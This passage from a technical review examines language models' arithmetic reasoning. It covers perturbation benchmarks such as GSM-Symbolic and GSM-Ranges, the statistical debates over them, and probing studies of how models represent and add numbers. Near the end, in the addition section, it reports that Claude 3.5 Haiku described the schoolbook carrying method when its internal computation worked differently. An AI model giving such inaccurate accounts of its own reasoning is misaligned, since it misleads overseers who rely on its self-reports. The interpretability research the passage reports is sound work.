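|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
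| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names moved scores less than changing only the numbers. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart across 50 sets of questions that differed only in names and values. Adding an irrelevant clause to the questions lowered scores, and most models didn't return to their earlier scores even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning formally.

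### Larger numbers

GSM-Symbolic keeps its numbers fairly small. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built GSM-Ranges to test larger ones. They picked 100 GSM8K problems that have only one- and two-digit numbers and need no division, then replaced the numbers at six levels of size. Level 1 uses new numbers with the same number of digits, level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each further level is ten times larger, up to 1 million to 10 million at level 6. Each level has 5,000 problems. When a problem multiplies two numbers, they enlarge only one so that the answers stay manageable.

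Shrestha and colleagues scored errors in calculating or copying numbers separately from errors in reasoning. When a model's answer was wrong, they had GPT-4o translate its working into a Python program, which would do the arithmetic correctly. If the program gave the right answer, the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. Otherwise, they counted a logical error. GPT-4o received a list of the problem's numbers but not the problem itself, because with the full text it tended to repair bad reasoning. The researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

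Eight of the nine models made more logical errors as the numbers got larger, although the reasoning needed was identical. Between levels 1 and 6, the logical error rate rose by 14 points for Gemma 2 2B, 10 for WizardMath 7B, and about 4 for Phi-3 Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hardly changed for GPT-4o.

This is better evidence than a fall in accuracy, because arithmetic slips can't explain it. However, large numbers can also make the story absurd, as when a problem about a teacher with 5 dance classes a day becomes one about 3,124,213 classes a day. A tester could separate the effect of size from that of absurdity by using topics where large numbers are normal, such as city populations or government budgets.

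### Chance, prompts and small models

Several researchers have argued that the drops on GSM-Symbolic are smaller, or mean less, than they seem. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, ICLR Blogposts 2025) compared each model's scores on the original and new problems. The difference was not statistically significant for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better.

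This is partly because the original score comes from only 100 questions. At 87%, its margin of error is 6.6 points either way, and testing 50 new versions of the same questions doesn't reduce it. The test could have missed a real drop of 3 or 4 points, so the result doesn't show that the 21 models were unaffected.

Two of the four exceptions may also be due to an error in Mirzadeh and colleagues' table. It gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version exactly the same score on the new problems (25.6, with a standard deviation of 3.25), although their original scores were 50 and 33. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score on the new problems. In each pair, one row was probably copied over the other. Without these two exceptions, the only significant changes are for Phi-2 and an early Mistral model, which both got worse.

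The spread between the 50 sets is also unsurprising. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gemma 2 9B's was 3. The best and worst of 50 sets normally lie four or five standard deviations apart, which is about 12 to 15 points for Gemma 2 9B.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a model's answers shouldn't be treated like coin tosses. A student who has mastered school maths but not advanced maths, for example, will score 50% every time on a test split evenly between the two. In their view, a model that understands a question should solve every version of it, so the variation itself counts against the model. They accept that people's scores vary too, but say they vary very little on problems this simple. They also grant that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

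The two sides mainly disagree about arithmetic slips. One published template replaces a total of 62 toys with a number from 100 to 500, which makes the sums harder. From Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on standalone additions, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the model would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the new range and 86.6% with a range closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the model's 5.9-point drop, though the estimate covers only one template.

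For Gemma 2 9B, arithmetic errors seem to explain less of the drop in score. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its answers and found 98.9% correct on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference lowers the chance of getting them all right by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 7.9 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others:

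log-odds of a right answer = baseline for the template + b × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original)

If b is below zero, the new versions are harder for the model. The effect was significant for eight of the 20 models, while chance alone would produce about one. The researchers then added a term for the size of the numbers, the sum of their base-10 logarithms. This sum is 3.5 for Joan's 70 and 43, and 7.5 for 7,000 and 4,300. The numbers in GSM-Symbolic were larger overall than those in the original questions, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight models.

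The prompt also mattered. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in four other styles, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop in any of them. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote Python but not when it answered in prose, so it probably struggled with arithmetic. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer in the new prose styles. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

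### The irrelevant clause in 2026

The statistical objections don't apply to GSM-NoOp, where Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop in accuracy for every model. The objection to that test is that some of the added clauses, which are meant to be irrelevant, may be relevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the NoOp test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause, meant to be irrelevant, for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 were usable. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant, and on those questions the three models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

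One clause that passed offers a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, but the customer buys fewer, so the discount doesn't apply. One that failed mentions that three of a player's baskets were "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". A careful person would probably subtract three points, so a model that does the same has not made a mistake.

The rerun shows that clauses need checking before they are treated as irrelevant, but it probably makes the models look slightly better than they are. A language model chose the clauses, and it may have kept mainly those that language models find easy to ignore. A second model kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first, and the two agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.32), although the drops in accuracy were within chance for both selections. With 117 questions and accuracy around 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points,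 so the rerun could have missed a small effect.

Some of the original clauses also seem fair. One problem asks what Liam should pay for school supplies now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90, a reading the wording hardly supports.

### Using, judging and creating shortcuts

New numbers can also change which method is best. A person can work out 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 − 2 × 34 = 3,332, but that shortcut doesn't help with 73 × 34. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice the difference. Its 4,800 multiple-choice questions cover eight kinds of shortcut, with 50 templates for each, numbers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 digits, and three versions of every item (a strong shortcut, a weak one and none).

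They tested five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B.

- **Using shortcuts.** On four-digit items with a strong shortcut, the models took it in 20% to 39% of answers when asked to work step by step, and in 68% to 86% when the prompt encouraged number sense and easy calculations. The second prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 15 points on eight-digit numbers. It didn't help the two 8-billion-parameter models.
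- **Judging them.** When asked whether a problem had a shortcut, GPT-4o-mini said yes every time. That was right for 66% of the items, and no other model scored higher.
- **Creating them.** Asked to write one problem with a shortcut and a matching one without, the models passed all of the researchers' checks on only 2% to 24% of attempts.

The judging result is weaker than it looks, because some of the problems classed as having no shortcut do have one. Zhuang and colleagues give 47 × 40 as an example, but working out 47 × 4 = 188 and adding a zero is surely a shortcut. Another is 33 × 87, which can be worked out as 33 × 90 − 99 = 2,871. A model that answers "yes" to these problems is arguably correct.

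Shortcuts may also have helped partly because they are brief. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, and a long multiplication written out digit by digit may not fit. None of the five models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the scores are not a guide to how the strongest models perform.

### Numbers that are rare in training text

If models learn arithmetic partly from examples, they should do better with numbers that appear often in their training data. Razeghi, Roberts and colleagues (2022) reported such a link in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, which Mirzadeh and colleagues summarise as finding a correlation between test performance and how often the terms occurred in the training data. Ni also lists the mix of numbers in training text as one of four root causes of poor numeracy.

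GSM-Ranges provides indirect support. Numbers below 1,000 make up 94.9% of the values in GSM8K and about 98% in two other popular sets of maths problems, SVAMP and MATH. Logical errors generally rose more between levels 1 and 3 than between levels 3 and 6. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that numbers past a certain size may all be about equally unfamiliar to a model. They present this as a conjecture because they didn't know what the models had trained on.

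The effects of a number's size and rarity are hard to separate, because larger numbers tend to be rarer and also take more tokens and more carrying. A cleaner test would use a model whose training data are public and compare numbers of equal length that differ in frequency, such as 2,000 and 2,963. In Ait Hou and colleagues' counting tests, frequency didn't explain OLMo's most common errors. Frequency probably does affect some models on some tasks, but this needs checking in each case.

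### Three readings of a drop

| Reading | What it predicts | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model matches patterns | It applies a familiar method where it doesn't fit, and reasons worse with unfamiliar numbers | The subtracted kiwis; more logical errors with large numbers in eight of nine models |
| The drop is noise, or lapses that people also have | Differences are within chance, grow with harder sums, and shrink when a program does the arithmetic | 21 of 25 models unchanged; Phi-2's drop gone when it wrote Python |
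| Strong models have outgrown the problem | The best models lose almost nothing | GPT-4o's 0.1-point drop on new numbers; 0 to 2 points lost to checked clauses in 2026 |

These readings mostly fit different models, so they conflict less than the debate suggests. The small models of 2024 depended on familiar problems to some extent. The evidence for this is the rise in logical errors on GSM-Ranges, not the noisier drops on GSM-Symbolic. Changing the numbers in a school problem already made little difference to strong models in 2024.

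The third reading has the least support because it relies on few models and on school problems that they almost always solve. Ni's rerun of GSM-Symbolic can't resolve the question, since faults in the run probably produced some of its scores. Strong models may still be sensitive to changes in harder problems or to very long numbers.

Ni instead attributes the fragility to models failing to link numerals to their values. That could explain trouble with large numbers, but not the kiwi problem, where both models read the 5 correctly and then used it when they shouldn't have.

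### Building a perturbed set

A tester can build a useful set from about 200 problems:

1. Replace the names and numbers with variables and write a short program that calculates the answer. Choose ranges that include the original values, and check that the template can reproduce the original problem.
2. Make each kind of change separately. If the names, numbers and wording all change at once, a drop has no clear cause.
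3. Have two people check a sample from every changed template, as for a paraphrase test, and be especially strict about irrelevant clauses.
4. Run the original problems a second time with a slightly reworded prompt. This shows how many answers change when the problems don't.
5. Run the larger numbers both with and without a calculator.
6. Compare the results problem by problem, counting those the model lost (right before, wrong after) and those it gained.

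Adding problems reduces the standard error of the change in score more than adding versions of the same problems. With one version per problem, the formula Mohsenvand used to compare two models gives this standard error. With several versions, the tester can take the share of versions solved for each problem, subtract the original result (1 or 0), and divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n, where n is the number of problems.

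An imaginary model that solved 188 of 200 original problems might give these results:

| Change | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt only | 5 | 4 | −0.5 | 2.9 |
| New numbers of the same length | 9 | 5 | −2.0 | 3.7 |
| Six-digit numbers | 34 | 4 | −15.0 | 6.0 |
| Six-digit numbers, with a calculator | 12 | 5 | −3.5 | 4.0 |
| An irrelevant number | 21 | 3 | −9.0 | 4.8 |
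| Another operation | 6 | 5 | −0.5 | 3.2 |

The small drop with new numbers of the same length is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the model had memorised the answers. The 15-point drop with six-digit numbers is outside that margin, but a calculator recovers 11.5 points, so most of the drop comes from arithmetic errors. If the drop had stayed the same with a calculator, the model would have been setting up the problems wrongly. The result on problems changed to need a different operation shows that the model uses the text and doesn't just repeat a familiar calculation.

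To find out why the irrelevant number lowered the score by nine points, the tester can work out the answer each of the 21 lost problems would give if the extra number were used in the calculation, such as 185 in the kiwi problem. If most of the model's wrong answers match these, it is using numbers it should ignore. If they don't, the longer text may have caused the errors, which the tester can check by adding an equally long clause without a number.

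## Looking for number values inside the model

A perturbation test shows when a model's answers go wrong, but not whether the model had the right value internally and failed to output it. If the model's weights are public, a tester can look for the value directly with a probe.

Language models process text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama 3 8B). A probe is a small model that learns to read something from this list, such as the value of a numeral. The simplest kind is linear:

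estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in the hidden state. Training the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that give the best estimates. The language model doesn't change.

To build a probe, a tester runs a large set of numerals through the model, records the hidden states, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. Each layer needs its own probe because information appears at different depths. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), Gemma 2 2B's hidden states on three-digit sums were not clearly grouped by digit at layer 15 but formed distinct groups by layer 25.

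A probe can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with number values, so it needs controls:

| Why a probe might score well anyway | Control |
|---|---|
| It memorised the training numbers | Test it on numbers it has never seen |
| Almost any long list of numbers would do | Run it on random lists and on an untrained model |
| It has fewer examples than weights | Add examples, and never judge it by its fit to the training data |
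| It reads the length of the numeral, not the value | Run it on letter strings with the same number of tokens |
| Guessing already scores well | Correct for chance, for example with kappa |

It is easy to use too few examples when fitting a probe. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a probe with 4,096 weights to 26 values. The probe fitted perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not show which layers mattered.

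### The 2019 starting point

Wallace, Wang and colleagues probed embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or tokens, in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019). In the list maximum task, the probe receives five numbers of similar size and picks the largest, so guessing is right 20% of the time. In the decoding task, it estimates the value of one number, and in the addition task, it estimates the sum of two. They trained each probe on 80% of the integers in a range and tested it on the other 20%. They also tested list maximum on numbers above the training range.

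| List maximum (accuracy in %) | 0–99 | 0–9,999 | Trained on 0–150, tested on 151–160 | Trained on 0–150, tested on 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lists | 16 | 21 | 17 | 15 |
| Untrained network that reads characters | 97 | 84 | 80 | 41 |
| GloVe | 90 | 72 | 19 | 21 |
| BERT | 95 | 52 | 35 | 14 |
| ELMo | 98 | 76 | 65 | 38 |

The probes did well inside the training range but failed outside it. The typical decoding error on numbers below 100 was 2.2 for GloVe and 3.2 for BERT, compared with 30 for random lists. A decoding probe trained on BERT with numbers from −500 to 500 gave most larger numbers a value near 500.

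Two of the controls make these results harder to interpret. The untrained network beat every pre-trained embedding on lists of numbers up to 9,999, so a probe can do fairly well using only the digits, not anything the model learned about numbers. Wallace and colleagues also gave the probe the values themselves, on a logarithmic scale, and it still picked the largest only 68% of the time on that range. A low score or a failure outside the training range can therefore come from the probe rather than the model.

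### Size on a logarithmic scale, or digit by digit

On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Cacioli measured the distances between hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, compared with 14% to 32% for even spacing. Logarithmic spacing was also the better fit for models from the Mistral and Qwen families.

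The evidence from other models is more mixed. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found roughly logarithmic spacing in several small models, though the amount of compression varied. They also tested random letter strings with the same token counts as the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the letter strings were ordered almost as regularly as the numbers, so length may explain part of the result for those two models.

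Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) argues that models store numbers digit by digit. Their probe places each digit on a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that 9 is next to 0. They trained it on 1,800 numbers and tested it on 200 others. It recovered every digit for 91% of the test numbers from Llama 3 8B and 92% from Mistral 7B, while a probe for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time.

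The two accounts are compatible. A logarithmic scale can separate 570 from 5,700 but barely separates 570 from 571, so telling those two apart requires the digits. Cacioli's 26 numbers included no pairs that close, while Levy and Geva required every digit to be right. The way a number is written probably matters as well. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that models judge how similar two numbers are partly by their values and partly by how many characters differ.

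A model can have a regular pattern in how it represents numbers without storing their values in a usable form. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in all the language models they examined. The same patterns appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in training text. The researchers then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. A linear probe could read a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings with a kappa of 0.85, but it did no better than chance on the LSTM's, although the LSTM's pattern was stronger.

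### What Yuchi and colleagues could read

Yuchi and colleagues used probes to find out why seven small models did so badly at comparing a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary digits. They trained linear probes on 8,000 pairs of numbers and tested them on 1,600. One probe estimated the base-2 logarithm of each number from the last token of its numeral. Another predicted which number was larger from the last token of the question, and a third estimated the ratio between the two numbers.

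In Mistral-7B, the size estimates had a median error of 2.3%, so about half the estimates for 570 would fall between 557 and 583. On numbers in real scientific papers, the median error was 19%, so about half would fall between roughly 480 and 680.

The 2.3% depends on the format of the questions. A probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation had an R² above 0.998 (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe explains). A probe trained only on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. Because the numbers ranged from two to nine digits, a probe with typical errors of about 25% could still reach an R² of 0.998.

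The size estimates were good enough to compare numbers that differed by a factor of two or more, but useless for numbers within about 15% of each other. The probe that judged the comparison directly did much better (all figures are accuracy in %):

| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after fine-tuning | Written answer after fine-tuning with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
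| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

On average, the probe was 39 points more accurate than the written answers. The gap was widest for Llama-2, whose hidden states almost always contained the right answer. The written answers were less accurate on longer numbers, but the probe was not.

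The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 8,000 examples, while the models had one example in the prompt. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 pairs, the average gap shrank to about 5 points, and Llama-3.1 did better than its probe. Some of the original gap was therefore due to the models' lack of training on the task.

They also fine-tuned the models with an extra term for the probe's errors:

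total loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

An extra training term pushes the model to make the comparison easier to read from its hidden states while it learns to answer. It raised the average from 91.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.8%. (The abstract mistakenly describes this as a gain over the base models.) Half of the gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and the changes for Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 could be due to chance. The extra term probably helps some models, but most of the improvement over the base models came from ordinary training.

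### Whether the probe does the work

If the hidden state at the end of the question contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe can subtract one from the other to tell which number is larger, even if the model never compared them. Yuchi and colleagues found that in four of the seven models, the comparison probe stayed accurate on close pairs, where estimates of the ratio were much worse. They think those four models had made the comparison themselves, but in the other three the probe may have made it.

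The problem is worse for the addition task in Wallace and colleagues' experiments, because the probe was a three-layer network and could have learned to add by itself. Its success shows that the embeddings contain the two values, but not that any model adds them.

Simpler probes reduce this risk but can miss values that a model stores in a more complicated way. Running a linear probe and a more flexible one on the same data shows how much the results depend on the choice of probe.

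### Whether the model uses the value

A model may hold a value without using it. To test whether it uses the value, researchers change the hidden state while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls this causal probing. Yuchi and colleagues didn't do this, and they acknowledge that their probes show what a model represents, not what it uses.

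Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses its internal representations of digits by changing them. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit halfway round the circle on which the model represents the digits 0 to 9, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random number, and came close to it about half the time. The model does use these representations, but it probably also holds the number in another form that the change didn't reach.

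Cacioli's results show that a tester can't judge how much a layer affects the model's answers by how clear its number pattern is. Pushing Llama 3 8B's hidden state towards "larger" or "smaller" at layer 5 changed its comparisons about four times as much as pushing it in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports the same contrast between early and late layers for the boundaries where numbers gain a digit.

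A change with no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the value, since the researcher may have pushed in the wrong direction. A large effect also needs careful interpretation. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, reports changing Llama 3.1 8B's answers about months by altering its internal sums, but only by making the signal many times stronger than normal.

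### How models add

Interventions have also shown how some models add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add, the models rotate the position of one number by the other, like moving the hand of a clock. When they replaced a number's hidden state in GPT-J with one built from the helix, the replacement had about 86% of the effect of the original. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

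Goodfire describes the same process as several small sums. For 6 + 8, the model adds the two numbers' remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 and gets 0, 4 and 4, so the last digit must be 4. The circle that repeats every 100 gives the rest of the answer. The model uses the same mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August.

On their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another works out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Asking a model how it calculates therefore can't replace examining its internal computation.

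Another account is that models add with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a simple rule, such as responding when the result falls in a certain range. This may partly describe the same mechanism, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 also fits the circle for last digits. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons work in different formats. Llama 3 8B got 97% of a set of multiplications right when they were written as Python code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. The researchers then copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from a correct run in one format into a failed run in another. This repaired more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons repaired almost none.

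The copied activity came from the same calculation, and some of it came from layers where a probe can already read the answer, so the repair may have carried over the answer and not the ability to calculate it. The repair does show that the formats share the neurons that lead to the answer.

### Reading a benchmark score beside a probe

A wrong answer on a benchmark can hide a correct internal value, and a right answer can come from a rough estimate and a rule about last digits. A probe helps to tell these cases apart:

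| Written answers | Probe | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accurate | The value doesn't reach the answer | Add examples, change the answer format or fine-tune |
| Wrong | Poor | The value is missing or the probe is too weak | Try other layers and a more flexible probe |
| Right | Accurate | The model may be using the value | Change the hidden state and watch the answer |
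| Right | Poor | A shortcut, or a form of storage the probe misses | Change the numbers, and probe digit by digit |

Cacioli's test of Mistral-7B-Instruct is an example of the first row. The model scored 50% when it had to pick the larger of two ordinary numerals by answering A or B, although its hidden states had the same logarithmic pattern as Llama's. The A-or-B format is the more likely cause, because the same model scored more than 97% on another set of comparisons between ordinary numerals. Cacioli doubts this and attributes the low score to a missing link between the stored value and the answer.

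When Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to add between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. Its error rates when comparing two numbers were similar whether they differed only in the hundreds (8%) or only in the units (6%). Errors like these suggest that a model is working digit by digit, and a tester can look for them in saved answers without seeing inside the model.

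Probing takes fairly little computation. Yuchi and colleagues used a single graphics processor, which took a few hours to extract the hidden states and about 40 minutes to train and test the probes for each model. But probing requires the model's weights, so they couldn't probe GPT-4.1. Fu and colleagues could read remainders from open models with up to 671 billion parameters, which suggests that large models store numbers in a similar way. We don't yet know whether large models also hold correct comparisons that they fail to write down, because the seven models found to do this all have 7 or 8 billion parameters.
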